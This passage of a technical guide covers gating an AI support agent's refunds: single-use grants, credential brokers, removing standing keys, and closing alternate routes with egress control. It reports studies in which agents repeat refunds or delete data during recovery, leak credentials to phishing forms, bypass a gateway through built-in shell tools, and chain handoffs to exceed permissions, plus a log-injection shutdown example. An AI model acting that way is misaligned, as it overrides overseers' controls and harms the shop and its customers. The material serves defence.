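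ZeroGate's service had Azure create each file only if no file of that name existed, then read the file back to compare its contents. In one test, Wang killed the process after it consumed the pass but before it sent the file. The gate refused the pass on a second attempt, and the test controller then recovered the file from the saved request and delivered it. In another test, the client discarded the service's reply and repeated the request, and the stored file did not change. Neither method works for a payment or an email unless the receiving service offers something similar.

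The recovery also had to finish within the pass's original five minutes, because the service checked the expiry again on every retry. The shop's grant lasts one minute, and an outage at the payment company can easily last longer. The adapter should therefore check the expiry only when it consumes the grant, and give a refund it has already admitted a separate, longer deadline for delivery.

### A new grant for a refund already paid

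The adapter's recovery procedure helps only if the agent doesn't start its own. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that write blocks of code to operate simulated everyday apps. When a block fails partway through, some of its changes have already taken effect, and the agent rewrites it and continues. In a sample from ten models, 30 of 143 confirmed partial executions (24.6% after weighting for how the sample was drawn) led to a harmful recovery that was still uncorrected at the end of the run. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an effect, and the rest deleted user data or took a new wrong action, such as ordering the wrong product.

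A support agent could do the same with refunds if a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. The agent concludes that the refund failed and proposes it again. The issuer approves the order, amount and card, and creates a second grant with a new nonce. The adapter has no record of this nonce, so it pays another 120 euros. An idempotency key based on the nonce doesn't prevent the second payment either.

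*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) calls this semantic replay and points out that tracking tokens stops only the reuse of an old token. It proposes tracking the authorisation behind the token instead, in shared state that changes atomically. For the shop, this means numbering each customer claim and allowing one refund per claim. The issuer would refuse a second grant for the claim if the first refund is complete, under way or unresolved. A genuine second refund on the same order would have a different claim number.

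The claim number must come from the shop's records, because if the model could choose it, a retry with a new number would look like a new claim. Searching the agent's history for repeated calls is a weaker substitute. Trofimov and Novikov found that such a rule caught 75% of duplicated effects but only 41% of all harmful recoveries.

### What ZeroGate measured

The extra steps take time, and the most detailed measurements come from Wang, whose employer, Ond Holdings, develops the platform that ZeroGate belongs to. ZeroGate calls its signed grant an ActionPass. Its gate does the following in one SQLite transaction:

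1. It reads the current policy version and other stored state, and ignores any values the caller supplies for them.
2. It checks the signature, the nonce and any limit on use.
3. It compares the pass with the action that the adapter has rebuilt from the final request.
4. If everything matches, it records the nonce as used and writes a receipt.
5. It saves the transaction and only then permits the request.

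If saving fails, the gate refuses the request. The nonce may still count as used, because the database can complete a write but fail to confirm it. The gate also can't check whether its stored policy version is current. If the shop withdraws a permission elsewhere and the change hasn't reached this database, a pass issued under the old policy still works.

The test of 4,800 Azure writes also compared two ways of scheduling the approval. In synchronous mode, a worker picked up a write and then asked the issuer for a pass. In prepared mode, the issuer had already signed passes for the whole batch. Both modes used the same issuer, gate and storage, and all 4,800 writes succeeded. The table shows the time from when a worker picked up a write until the gate permitted it, and the mean time for the complete process.

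| Workers | Pickup to permission, 95th percentile: synchronous | Pickup to permission, 95th percentile: prepared | Complete process, mean: synchronous | Complete process, mean: prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 ms | 11.4 ms | 53 ms | 4,257 ms |
| 8 | 45.4 ms | 10.3 ms | 131 ms | 1,577 ms |
| 32 | 334.0 ms | 9.8 ms | 484 ms | 2,013 ms |

Preparing the passes made the last step faster but the whole process slower. In one prepared write, approval and signing took 7 milliseconds, the final check 7, the upload 103 and the verification 16. The remaining 1,162 milliseconds were almost all waiting, mainly for the rest of the batch. Wang therefore claims that preparation changes when the work happens, not that it saves time.

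The large gap at 32 workers is partly due to congestion, because in synchronous mode many workers were requesting passes from the issuer while others were uploading. All the workers also ran in one process and took turns at the gate, so the test did not measure how SQLite, which allows only one writer at a time, performs when 32 processes try to write at once.

Preparation could help the shop when it knows the refunds in advance, for example if a manager approves a list in the morning and a worker pays them at noon. The grants would then have to stay valid for more than one minute. In a chat, the shop learns which purchase to refund and how much only when the customer asks, so it would still have to use the synchronous order.

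This step also relies on a trusted client. The storage service checked that the receipt matched the pass but not that the gate had issued the receipt, so a client with the service's access token could have forged one.

### Why the published latencies don't compare

The Open Agent Passport's median of 53 milliseconds and aiAuthZ's maximum of 0.03 milliseconds might suggest that aiAuthZ is more than a thousand times faster. But the clocks cover different work:

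| Measurement | What the time covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroGate, prepared: 95th percentile of about 10 to 11 ms | Rebuilding the action, checking the pass, saving the nonce and receipt | The earlier approval and signing, the upload |
| ZeroGate, synchronous: 95th percentile of 25 to 334 ms | The same work plus the request to the issuer, approval and signing | The upload |
| Open Agent Passport, cloud: median of 53 ms | Looking up the agent's credential, applying the policy, signing the decision | The client's network trip, writing the audit log |
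| Open Agent Passport, local: median of 174 ms | The decision on the same machine, including the overhead of a separate Python process | Any network trip |
| aiAuthZ: at most 0.03 ms | Applying the policy inside the gateway | The network trip to the gateway |

Uchibeke breaks the 53 milliseconds down into about 20 for the credential, 15 for the policy, 10 for the signature and 8 for handling the web request. Writing the audit log takes another 9, but the service does this after it has answered. The response is faster as a result, but a crash could lose the record of a call that went ahead. The published procedure doesn't consume a nonce, so the shop would have to add that step, which would take more time.

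Kodathala is less clear about what the 0.03-millisecond figure covers, describing it in one passage as a local policy evaluation and in another as including two encrypted database writes. Waiting for a disk to confirm two writes would normally take much longer, so the figure probably leaves out that wait. It also leaves out the nonce check, which aiAuthZ performs earlier, when the user's message arrives.

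A median, a 95th percentile and a maximum also describe different parts of the results. For a fairer comparison, the shop would have to run each system on its own machines and time every refund from the agent's proposal to the payment service's response. Customers may not notice the difference, since model calls in Kodathala's tests took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds.

### The cost of failing closed

With grants, a refund needs a working issuer and a working nonce database as well as the payment service. If each of the two new components is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are available about 99.8% of the time. That leaves roughly 86 minutes in a 30-day month when the shop can't process refunds that need a grant.

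None of the published tests measures this loss of availability in a live system. Wang's 4,800 writes all succeeded, and Leong names lost availability as a risk of failing closed but ran no load tests. Overload can have the same effect as an outage. ZeroGate's gate waits up to five seconds for the database's write lock and refuses the request if it doesn't get it. An attacker could cause such refusals by flooding the adapter with calls. Verifying the signature before opening the transaction, as in the shop's procedure, keeps forged grants from occupying the lock.

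Failing open would avoid the lost refunds, but it would let calls bypass the gate during any outage. An attacker could then get an unauthorised refund by first overloading the issuer or the database. Wang warns in particular against a fallback hidden in ordinary retry code, where nobody may notice that calls are running without a check.

When the issuer is down, the shop can limit the disruption without letting refunds through unchecked. Order lookups can continue under the ordinary access token. Refund proposals can wait in a queue, and the issuer can create their grants once it is working again, so that no grant expires while its refund is queued. For refunds that can't wait, a manager can use an emergency procedure with its own login, a low limit and a separate log. The runtime must have no access to that login. Someone has to enter these emergency refunds in the shared record before the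 queue restarts, or customers whose requests are still queued will be refunded twice.

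## Taking standing credentials away from the runtime

Suppose the refund adapter carries out every check correctly, but an old settings file still gives the agent runtime a copy of the payment service's API key. The runtime can then skip the adapter and send its own request:

```
POST /refunds
Authorization: Bearer PAYMENT-KEY

{"order": "4471", "amount": "1200.00",
 "currency": "EUR", "destination": "card_8f21"}
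```

The payment service pays 1,200 euros without requiring a grant. The API key is a standing credential, meaning a key, password or token that works for many calls over a long time. As long as the runtime has a standing credential that permits refunds, the gate is only advisory for refunds.

Replacing the key with a better credential, such as a DPoP token, doesn't change this if the runtime still holds it. The shop therefore has to find out what the runtime holds and move anything that can be used to pay a refund to a place the runtime can't reach.

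### Agents disclose secrets they can read

A key that the agent can read is a risk even if nobody has broken into the runtime. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) argue in *CapSeal* that encrypting stored secrets is not enough, because the agent is most exposed when it uses a secret. At that moment it can act with the secret or reveal it to someone else.

Okta, which sells identity products, tested how agents handle such secrets by running OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, with several models (Kirk and Daly, 2026, *Phishing the agent*). The testers asked an agent running dolphin-mistral:7b, a model without the usual safety restrictions, to fill in an inquiry form on a mock website. It entered its whole credential store in the email field, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub token. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on a Wi-Fi password from a Mac's keychain, to which the user had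 earlier given it permanent access. Another agent supplied the refresh token for a test Gmail account and then warned that the user should revoke it.

Other agents were more careful, and one refused to write code that would have exposed the live credentials in its context. Kirk and Daly show that disclosure happens but give no success rates, and some of their tests assumed that an attacker already controlled the user's chat account. VPN Central's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into leaking credentials in phishing simulation* describes a similar lab test by the security company Varonis, in which an agent emailed mock cloud keys and database credentials to an outside address.

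An attacker who obtains the payment key this way can use it to issue refunds from any computer that can reach the payment service, even after the agent is shut down.

### Making the inventory

The inventory should start at the payment service, whose administration page usually lists the active keys. The shop should find out who holds each key that can make refunds. If nobody knows who holds a key, the shop should assume that the runtime might have it.

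The next step is to list what the runtime can read or use. A program normally inherits the environment variables of the program that started it and has the file permissions of its user account, so the list will probably include items that don't appear in the runtime's own settings.

| Place | What may be there | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Keys set at start-up, which child programs usually inherit | Which ones the runtime needs |
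| Configuration files and shell profiles | Keys in settings, start-up scripts and `.env` files | Which accounts can read them |
| Tool code | Keys that a developer wrote into a plug-in or MCP server | Whether the service still accepts them |
| Command-line logins | Saved logins for cloud, code-hosting or payment tools, and SSH keys | Whose authority they carry |
| Password stores | Items that a user has permanently approved | Whether each use needs a new confirmation |
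| Cloud machine identity | Temporary credentials available to programs on that machine | Which services and stored secrets they open |
| Browser sessions | Administration pages where someone is already logged in | Whether those pages can issue refunds |
| Tool results, chats and memory | Tokens in replies, or passwords that users typed | How long the runtime keeps them |

These exposures occur in practice. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that many agent frameworks guide developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, reports a fleet audit that found credentials in shell profiles, `.env` files, and configuration files that every user could read. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) found working keys for language-model services in the published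 code of MCP servers. The threat list *MCP-38* (2026) also includes tokens that pass through a proxy, where other code in the same process may be able to read them.

For each item, the shop should record which effects it allows, when it expires, who can revoke it, and whether it can create or fetch other credentials. That last ability is easy to miss. A workload identity, for example, identifies a running program without a separate password. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a feature of HashiCorp Vault, a secret store, that lets an agent exchange its workload identity for a Vault token and retrieve secrets. A search of that agent's files might find no payment key, even though the agent could fetch one at any time.

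The inventory should identify keys by name and last few characters, because a list of complete keys would be a valuable target. Someone outside the runtime should compile it, because a compromised runtime could leave some keys out. An agent in one of Kirk and Daly's tests did report accurately on the secrets in its own configuration, but that result doesn't rule out omissions by a compromised runtime.

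### Four places to keep the authority

Once the shop knows which credentials permit refunds, it has four main remedies. It can combine them, for example by putting a key with limited permissions in a broker.

| Remedy | What the runtime holds | What a compromised runtime can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Credential broker | A means of calling the broker | Send any request that the broker allows |
| Service that accepts only the adapter | A means of calling the adapter | Propose refunds and use valid grants |
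| Credential for each call | A short-lived, limited credential | Use it within its limits, and request more |
| Narrower standing credential | A lasting key with fewer rights | Use all of those rights until someone revokes the key |

### A credential broker

A credential broker stores the payment key and attaches it to a request only after authorising that request. Kodathala's aiAuthZ does this with named placeholders. The agent refers to a secret by name, and the gateway replaces the name with the real value when it forwards the call. In an illustrative notation, the change looks like this:

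```
Runtime sends:      Authorization: Bearer {{refund_key}}
Service receives:   Authorization: Bearer PAYMENT-KEY
```

The runtime can log the placeholder or show it to the model without revealing the key. If the runtime sends the placeholder directly to the payment service, the service refuses the request because the placeholder is not a valid key.

The shop would have to turn on aiAuthZ's optional forwarding mode, because otherwise the runtime makes the call itself and needs its own credential. The runtime also keeps a service token that identifies it to the gateway. During an active chat, a compromised runtime has both this token and the identifier of the user's latest verified message, so it can request anything the policy allows that user.

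Kodathala considers the broker the strongest of his three measures against bypassing the gateway, ahead of network restrictions and a check for overlapping built-in tools. He reasons that a tool that avoids the gateway cannot reach any secrets. This is true only if the shop has moved every relevant secret to the gateway, since a forgotten browser session would still give the tool access. His published experiments test the policy decisions but not how well the broker protects secrets.

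How much a broker protects the shop depends on what it checks. *Caging the Agents* gives each agent container a companion container that holds the agent's credentials and forwards its requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can use this proxy but can't get the credentials. The proxy limits the request rate, the destinations and the size of each request. These limits don't cover the amount of a refund, so a compromised runtime could send one for 1,200 euros instead of 120 through a proxy that had only these rules. The design still helps, because the attacker loses access when the shop disconnects the agent.

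Jin and colleagues want a broker to construct narrowly defined requests instead of acting as a general proxy. Their prototype, CapSeal, first gives the agent a handle, a reference that works only in one session and for a limited number of calls. When the agent uses the handle, the broker does the following:

1. It checks the session, the expiry, the nonce and the remaining number of calls.
2. It compares the HTTP method, host and path with those that the handle permits.
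3. It limits the size and headers of the request, and rejects any authorization header that the agent supplies.
4. It checks the body against a fixed format and refuses the call if the format is wrong.
5. It adds the secret, sends the request and removes credentials from the reply.

Fixing the host is essential because a broker that filled in placeholders for any destination could send the payment key to a server the attacker controls. The shop should also exclude operations that create new keys, since the reply would give the runtime a new credential.

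These checks could still let a refund of 1,200 euros through, so the broker must also require the single-use grant. In the shop, the simplest solution is to make the refund adapter the broker for the payment key, so that one component checks the grant and attaches the key.

### A gateway key that chooses its own profile

A broker can keep the payment key safe and still let the wrong agent use it. Help Net Security's October 2026 report *AI Agent Gateway* describes an open-source gateway from Tuskira that has this risk in one of its settings.

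An agent sends the gateway a key and the name of a profile with every request. The gateway verifies the key and checks whether the profile allows the requested tool. If so, it takes the real credential from an encrypted store and attaches it to the outgoing call. This check runs on every call, so the gateway refuses a tool outside the profile even if the agent learns the tool's name.

But if nobody has bound the gateway key to a profile, the caller can name any profile in a request header. Suppose the shop has these two profiles:

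```
support:   order_lookup
finance:   order_lookup, refund_create
```

If the support agent's key isn't bound to a profile, a compromised runtime can write `finance` in the header and use the refund tool, even though the payment key never leaves the gateway. The shop can fix this by binding the support agent's key to the `support` profile, then test the fix by naming `finance` with that key and checking that the gateway refuses.

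With any broker, a name supplied by the caller can select among permissions the caller already has, but it must not grant new ones. If the gateway checks only the tool, binding the profile doesn't limit the refund amount, so the adapter behind the gateway still needs a grant.

The demonstration setup also stores the text of model requests and responses, up to 1 MiB each, so a token in a tool result may end up in the stored text. One setting turns this storage off. The supplied Docker configuration permits connections to the host machine for local testing, and Tuskira tells users to remove this permission on shared systems.

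### A service that accepts only the adapter

When the shop runs the target system itself, it can restrict access there. Its order database can accept refund entries only from the refund adapter, which proves its identity with a private key. The runtime then can't write a refund to the database even if it knows the address.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies this idea to Kubernetes, a system that runs software in containers across a cluster of machines. Each agent and tool server has its own account, and the tool servers hold the credentials for changing the cluster. A second policy, in the Kubernetes API server, blocks the agents' accounts from deleting workloads or reducing them to zero copies. It still applies if someone calls the API directly with an agent's stolen token.

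The sample policy covers only accounts in the agents' namespace (a named section of the cluster), but the tool servers that make the changes run in a different one. Podala Narasimha's architecture calls for policies on both groups of accounts, so an operator who copied only the sample could leave the tool servers' accounts unchecked. The design has no test results yet.

The runtime must not have access to the adapter's private key, or it could impersonate the adapter. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping agents' keys in hardware that does not export them, restricting each key to one service, and requiring human approval for individual actions. The hardware can stop an attacker from copying a key, but a compromised program may still be able to use the key through the hardware. Requiring approval for each action addresses this misuse.

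At an outside payment company, the closest equivalent is to leave refund rights only on the adapter's key.

### A new credential for each call

The runtime can receive a new credential for each approved call instead of holding one lasting key. In Agent Control Plane's *Gateway API Reference*, the agent submits a request for an action, such as opening a pull request. After a reviewer approves the action, the gateway returns a signed token limited to one tool, one repository and the approved request.

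This token is much narrower than a general GitHub token. But the documented limits don't mention the contents of the change, so the shop would have to check whether a compromised runtime could submit different code under the approved request. Tools that only read data don't need this token. That exemption may suit public code but not customer records, because reading a record can disclose it.

The limits must also apply wherever the runtime can send the credential. A token for one exact refund works directly with the payment company only if the company can enforce that limit. Otherwise, the adapter must hold the payment key and check the token.

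Podala Narasimha prefers workload identities to static keys because they provide scoped, rotating credentials whose use appears in the cloud provider's records. A copied credential soon expires, but an attacker who stays inside the runtime can keep getting new ones through automatic renewal. The shop must therefore limit what the identity can obtain as well as how long each credential lasts.

### A narrower key where one must stay

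If the runtime needs a standing credential, the shop should at least issue one that doesn't permit the protected effect. For example, a support agent that looks up payments can have a read-only key. A compromised runtime could still read every record the key covers, so the shop should also limit which records and fields the key can read, where the service allows it.

Podala Narasimha gives agents read-only roles by default and excludes access to stored secrets, token creation and permission settings, any of which could let an agent obtain wider rights later. The equivalent mistake at the payment company would be to issue a key that cannot make refunds but can create another key that can.

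Each agent should also have its own key. If the support agent and the accounting system share one, the shop can't revoke the agent's access without also cutting off the accounting system, and the payment company's log won't show which of them sent a request.

### Services with only one broad key

Some services offer a single key with full access. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) probed 7,973 live MCP servers and found that 2,312, or 29%, relied on static tokens or API keys. Another 2,428 used OAuth. The count doesn't show how many of the static keys give full access, but a design that works only with OAuth would exclude many existing servers.

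The shop can keep such a key in the adapter and write a small function for each operation it needs. The refund function accepts an order, an amount and a card, and gives the caller no way to use the key for other requests. Where the service supports several accounts, using a separate one with a small balance also limits the loss if the adapter fails.

Moving the key has no effect if the service doesn't require one. The same study found a customer database on an MCP server that anyone could query without logging in. It held over 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The inventory should therefore include effects that need no credential, and the shop has to add authentication or another barrier at the service.

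### Tools under the user's own account

A coding agent on a developer's laptop often runs under her account. Its commands can then use her saved logins, even though nobody gave the agent credentials. Deleting a file may need only her ordinary file permissions, so there is no secret for a broker to withhold.

The agent should run under a separate account or in a container, without access to her home directory, browser profile or password store. She can copy in the project files it needs. If the agent must perform a protected action, such as publishing a release, a broker under another account can hold the login and require a grant. Kirk and Daly say password managers and Apple's keychain are much safer than plain configuration files, but their Wi-Fi password test shows that a permanent approval can remove much of the benefit.

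CapSeal uses this separation for SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines. Its broker keeps the SSH key and runs approved commands itself. Jin and colleagues chose not to let the agent request signatures made with the key, because such an interface would be hard to limit. The broker also checks the remote machine's own key, so it doesn't send the command to a different machine with the same name.

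The CapSeal threat model assumes that the operating system separates local processes and that the attacker has no administrator rights. An agent with administrator rights on the broker's laptop may be able to read the broker's memory or replace its program. In that case, the broker should run on another machine, or the agent should run in its own virtual machine.

### Revoking a key that has already spread

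Deleting the payment key from the runtime's settings doesn't disable copies in backups, chat histories, logs or an attacker's files. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found 1,748 valid keys for 14 services exposed on the web, for an average of 12 months. Those keys came from websites, not agents, but an old agent key can be just as easy to overlook.

In a planned change, the shop can replace the key in this order:

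1. Create a new key with only the rights the adapter needs.
2. Install it in the adapter without passing it through the runtime.
3. Make a test refund through the adapter.
4. Revoke the old key at the payment service.
5. Confirm that the service refuses the old key, and watch for further attempts to use it.

If someone may already have stolen the old key, the shop should revoke it first and accept that refunds will stop until the new one works. It must also look for anything created with the old key, such as other keys, logins or scheduled payments, because these may keep working after it is revoked. Access tokens that a service checks only by their signature may also keep working until they expire.

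A broker makes later incidents easier to handle because the shop can cut off a compromised runtime by cancelling its access to the broker, without replacing a payment key that the runtime never had. Podala Narasimha similarly proposes one rehearsed procedure that revokes an agent's identity, closes its gateway sessions, isolates its network and shuts it down. He argues that revoking its identity and gateway access is enough when every path goes through the gateway. That reasoning fails if the agent has already copied a key that works outside the gateway.

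### Recording the risk of a key that stays

Suppose an accounting plug-in inside the runtime needs the payment key and can't yet use the adapter. The payment company offers only one kind of key. The shop decides to keep the plug-in until December and records the exception:

```
credential:       payment key ending in 7f3a
holder:           accounting plug-in in the agent runtime
reason:           plug-in cannot call the adapter
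possible effects: any refund; reading all payment records
refund limit:     5,000 euros a day, set at the payment company
detection:        hourly comparison of refunds with used grants
revocation:       on-call engineer, about 10 minutes
owner:            head of payments
review date:      1 December 2026
gate status:      advisory for refunds
```

The record must cover the whole runtime because other code in the same process may be able to read the key, even though only the plug-in is supposed to use it. The payment company has to enforce the refund limit, because a compromised runtime could ignore a limit in its own settings.

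Every hour, the shop matches each refund at the payment company with a used grant or a recorded emergency refund. A refund that matches neither suggests that somebody used the key directly. The comparison can't prevent that refund, and an attacker could spend the whole daily limit of 5,000 euros before the next check. It also can't detect someone reading the payment records, so the shop needs the payment company's access logs for that and should count the records' possible disclosure as part of the risk.

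## Closing other routes to the same effect

With the payment key in the adapter, the runtime can no longer send its own requests to the payment company, but it may have other ways to get a refund paid. Kodathala ran into this problem when testing two agent runtimes with an external gateway while their built-in shell, file and web tools were still switched on. The model used the built-in tools to carry out the sensitive action without calling the gateway.

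The paper describes this test in one sentence and doesn't report the number of runs, the model or the action, so the test shows that the bypass can happen but not how often. The bypass probably happens because the model chooses from a single list of tools, and a built-in shell looks at least as useful as a gateway tool that might refuse the command. In a separate test, the calls did reach the gateway. A model tried to run a forbidden shell command, read secrets, send data out through a web request and delete the audit log, and the gateway blocked all four attempts.

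An alternate route is any way to produce the protected effect without going through the gated tool adapter. The gate is advisory while any such route is open.

### Making a route inventory

The shop can look for alternate routes in five steps:

1. Name the protected effect by its result. "No call to `refund_create` without a grant" is too narrow, because the customer could receive the same 120 euros as a bank transfer or a voucher. "No money or store credit goes to a customer without a grant" covers all three.
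2. List the places where that result can happen. Here they are the payment company, the bank account and the store-credit system.
3. For each place, list every component that can make it happen, including components outside the runtime.
4. Find out whether the runtime can influence each component. It might call the component, write something that the component reads, or ask another agent or a person to use it.
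5. For every route found, require a grant or make the component unable to produce the effect.

Starting from the money matters because the runtime's tool list doesn't show jobs, programs and agents that run elsewhere. For the refund on order 4471, the inventory might look like this:

| Route | How it could pay the customer | How the shop can close it |
|---|---|---|
| General web tool | It sends a request to the payment company | Remove the tool and block the company's address |
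| Shell or code execution | A script sends the request or uses a saved login | Run commands in a sandbox without logins or network access |
| Browser | It opens a payment page where an employee is logged in | Use a separate browser profile and block the page's address |
| Accounting plug-in | It uses the payment key that it still holds | Move its refunds to the adapter and take away its key |
| Store-credit tool | It issues a voucher for 120 euros | Require a grant in the tool's adapter |
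| Finance agent | It pays a refund because the support agent asks | Require a grant for its refunds too |
| Nightly returns job | It refunds every order marked "returned" | Require a grant for each refund, or stop the agent from setting that status |
| Payout file | A bank-transfer program pays every line in the file | Deny the runtime's account write access to the file |
| Email tool | An employee pays the refund by hand after reading a message | Have employees enter such requests on the approval page |

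The returns job is easy to miss because the agent can trigger it with only permission to change an order's status, which looks harmless in a list of tools. Hours later, the job pays the refund with its own key, even if someone has since shut the agent down. If the job must request a grant from the issuer, the usual refund policy applies to it too. The shop should also check whether the runtime can create scheduled jobs of its own.

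An agent can also get around its limits by handing a task to another agent. In Das's example, an agent that may only search hands a task to a second agent, which runs a shell command. Neither agent exceeds its own permissions, but together they do something the first was not allowed to do. The draft therefore treats each handoff as an action that needs approval, and permission to search doesn't give the second agent access to a shell or a payment tool.

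In the shop, the support agent's limits should therefore apply to a refund that the finance agent makes on its behalf. To enforce this, the issuer needs a record of where the request came from. A compromised finance agent could present the request as its own, so it is safer for the two agents to communicate through a service that records the sender and passes that record to the issuer.

Shells and code interpreters are hard to gate because one tool can produce many different effects. Das lists as a remaining risk that a generated argument may itself be a program the tool will run. For example, a `database_query` tool that accepts any SQL command can start a refund if its commands can mark an order as returned. The text of a command may not show everything it will do, so it is usually easier to limit what the tool can reach, such as by giving it a database account that can only read orders.

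### The alternate-path rule

Das's draft formally requires closing these routes. It lists several paths that may lead to the same effect: MCP, a direct web request, a browser, a shell, a helper program, and a write to memory or a file. Each path must either enforce the draft's checks or be unable to produce the effect. In the draft's example, the requirement still applies when a call moves from the tool dispatcher to `curl`, a command-line program for web requests.

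If the agent doesn't need a route, blocking it is usually better than requiring a grant, because there is no extra check to maintain. The support agent has no reason to open the payment company's administration page, so the shop can block it. The agent does need to issue store credit for some complaints, so the store credit tool should require a grant.

The rule has no exception for an accepted risk. Das requires implementers to treat a path around the check as a failure to meet the specification, not as a best effort. The shop therefore could not claim conformance for refunds while the accounting plug-in keeps its key, even though the shop has recorded the exception and set a daily limit.

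The draft doesn't explain how to find these routes. It suggests that operators confirm four conditions in their production logs, including that no other route can complete the same effect without the same checks. Logs are weak evidence for this condition, because the adapter's log doesn't record refunds that bypass the adapter, and no log shows a route that nobody has used. The shop therefore also has to try each route, as the later section on testing explains.

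### Checking for built-in tools

The weakest of Kodathala's three measures against the bypass is a conformance checker, a command-line program that scans the configuration files of common runtimes. It reports a failure if the gateway appears there alongside built-in shell, file or web tools that overlap with it.

In the published test of two configurations, the checker correctly passed the locked-down one and failed the one that left the overlapping tools on. Such a check can still miss a tool that a plug-in adds at runtime, or a setting in a file it doesn't scan.

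The checker is still useful because an update can switch a tool back on without anyone noticing. Kodathala recommends running it in continuous integration, the automatic checks that run whenever developers change the software. The shop can block the release if the check fails.

An existing tool can change too. In Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes architecture, the gateway records a hash of each tool's description and input format when someone approves the tool. If either changes, the gateway stops using the tool server until a person reviews it. The hash doesn't cover the server's code, so a tool could gain a new effect while its description stays the same. The architecture therefore also requires signed software images with a fixed digest.

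Removing a built-in tool from the configuration stops the model from calling it but doesn't stop the runtime's process from opening a network connection. An attacker who runs code inside the runtime can therefore connect without the tool.

### Egress control

Many machines can connect to any internet address by default. Egress control restricts which network destinations a machine or process can reach. For an agent runtime, the safest starting point is to block all outgoing connections and then allow only the ones it needs.

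Egress control gives the shop a second safeguard after removing credentials. If someone accidentally copies the payment key back into the runtime, the runtime still can't reach the payment company to use it. But egress control can't keep the key secret, because the agent could write it in a chat reply.

The restriction has to apply outside the runtime. Many programs send their web traffic through a proxy if an environment variable contains its address, but a program can ignore the variable and connect directly. The proxy setting is therefore advisory, and it becomes binding only if the network blocks every connection that doesn't go through the proxy.

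In aiAuthZ's egress-locked profile, the agent runs on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway. The profile also mounts no part of the host machine's file system. Kodathala reasons that a built-in tool that avoids the gateway then has nowhere to act. The shop could build a similar network with Docker Compose, a tool for running several containers together:

```
networks:
  agent-net:
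    internal: true
  outside: {}

services:
  agent-runtime:
    networks: [agent-net]
  gateway:
    networks: [agent-net, outside]
```

The runtime can reach the gateway because both are on `agent-net`, but only the gateway is also on `outside`, so the runtime's shell can't connect to the payment company. The shell also can't write to the payout file because no host folders are mounted.

The runtime can still reach anything else on `agent-net`, so the shop shouldn't put an unprotected order database there. The shop should also check whether the containers can reach services on the host machine. If the runtime uses a hosted model, its requests to the model would also have to go through the gateway under this profile.

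Kodathala reports no attempt to break out of this profile. The deployment test put the gateway on a separate virtual machine next to OpenClaw and confirmed that the gateway refused a shell call from a user without the necessary role. The test did not let an agent carry out destructive actions on an unprotected machine, because that could have caused real harm.

### The Kubernetes reference architecture

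Podala Narasimha applies the same approach to agents that manage software on a Kubernetes cluster. The design blocks all traffic to and from the agents by default, then allows outgoing connections only to the gateway, one model endpoint, and the cluster's DNS service, which translates hostnames into network addresses.

The agents have no route to the Kubernetes API server, which handles changes to the cluster. Only the tool servers behind the gateway can reach that server. An agent therefore has to go through the gateway to restart a program, even if it has a shell and knows the API server's address.

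The shop could adapt these rules by having the runtime connect directly to the issuer and the adapters, because the refund adapter is itself an MCP server.

| Component | Outgoing connections the shop allows |
|---|---|
| Agent runtime | DNS, issuer, order-lookup adapter, refund adapter, model endpoint |
| Issuer | DNS, the shop's order and payment records, approval service |
| Refund adapter | DNS, grant database, payment company |
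| Sandbox for generated code | None |

The adapters need their own restrictions. If the order-lookup adapter could reach any address, an attacker who took it over could send customer records to an outside server. Podala Narasimha gives a similar example, in which a tool server turns malicious after an update but can't send secrets to an arbitrary host because its outgoing traffic is blocked by default.

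Some mistakes would make these network rules ineffective. Kubernetes accepts a standard network policy even if the cluster's network software doesn't enforce it. An agent that could edit the policy could allow itself outbound connections. The architecture's sample policy at the API server wouldn't prevent that edit because it covers only two kinds of running workload, so account permissions have to protect the network rules.

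The sample network policy also lets agents look up any hostname. A compromised runtime could put small pieces of data into the names it looks up, and the DNS service might pass those names to a server that an attacker controls. The shop can prevent this by allowing lookups only for the destinations on its list.

The architecture has further checks behind the network rules. In one example, an attacker uses a log message to instruct an agent to shut down a shop's checkout service. A separate agent reads the log and passes on a summary as quoted text. If the planning agent proposes the shutdown anyway, the gateway blocks it, or, if the gateway is misconfigured, a policy at the API server does.

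Podala Narasimha counts these untested checks as three independent points an attack must defeat. Only the gateway and API server checks work regardless of how the model behaves, since quoted text can still mislead a model. The API server's check also has to cover the tool servers' accounts, which the sample policy omits.

### Rules based on hostnames

Outside services often change their network addresses, so a rule with a fixed address may suddenly block a service that the agent needs. A name-based rule lists a hostname instead, and the network software allows the addresses that DNS returns for that name. Podala Narasimha compares the support for such rules in three managed Kubernetes services as of late 2026:

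| Service | Support for name-based rules | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon EKS | Not in its own network policy software | The operator has to add the network software Cilium or force traffic through a proxy |
| Azure AKS | In a paid add-on that uses Cilium | Microsoft notes possible slowdowns above roughly 1,000 requests per second for each pod |
| Google GKE | With its Dataplane V2 networking | At most 50 addresses for each hostname |

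A pod is a group of one or more containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit. The 1,000-request figure is unlikely to matter for a support agent, which makes few requests. An operator who assumes that name-based rules are built into Amazon's service could end up with no working restriction.

Name-based rules also have limits that don't depend on the provider. Several websites may share one address, so a rule that allows one of them can let through connections to the others. A rule that checks only names and addresses also can't distinguish requests to the same service. If the shop allows the payment company's hostname for looking up payments, the rule also allows connections for refunds.

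A proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic can make finer distinctions, such as allowing lookups but refusing refunds. This gives it access to customer data and credentials, so the shop has to protect it as carefully as the gateway. The alternative in the shop's design is to keep the payment company off the runtime's list and send lookups through an adapter.

### What an allowed destination can do

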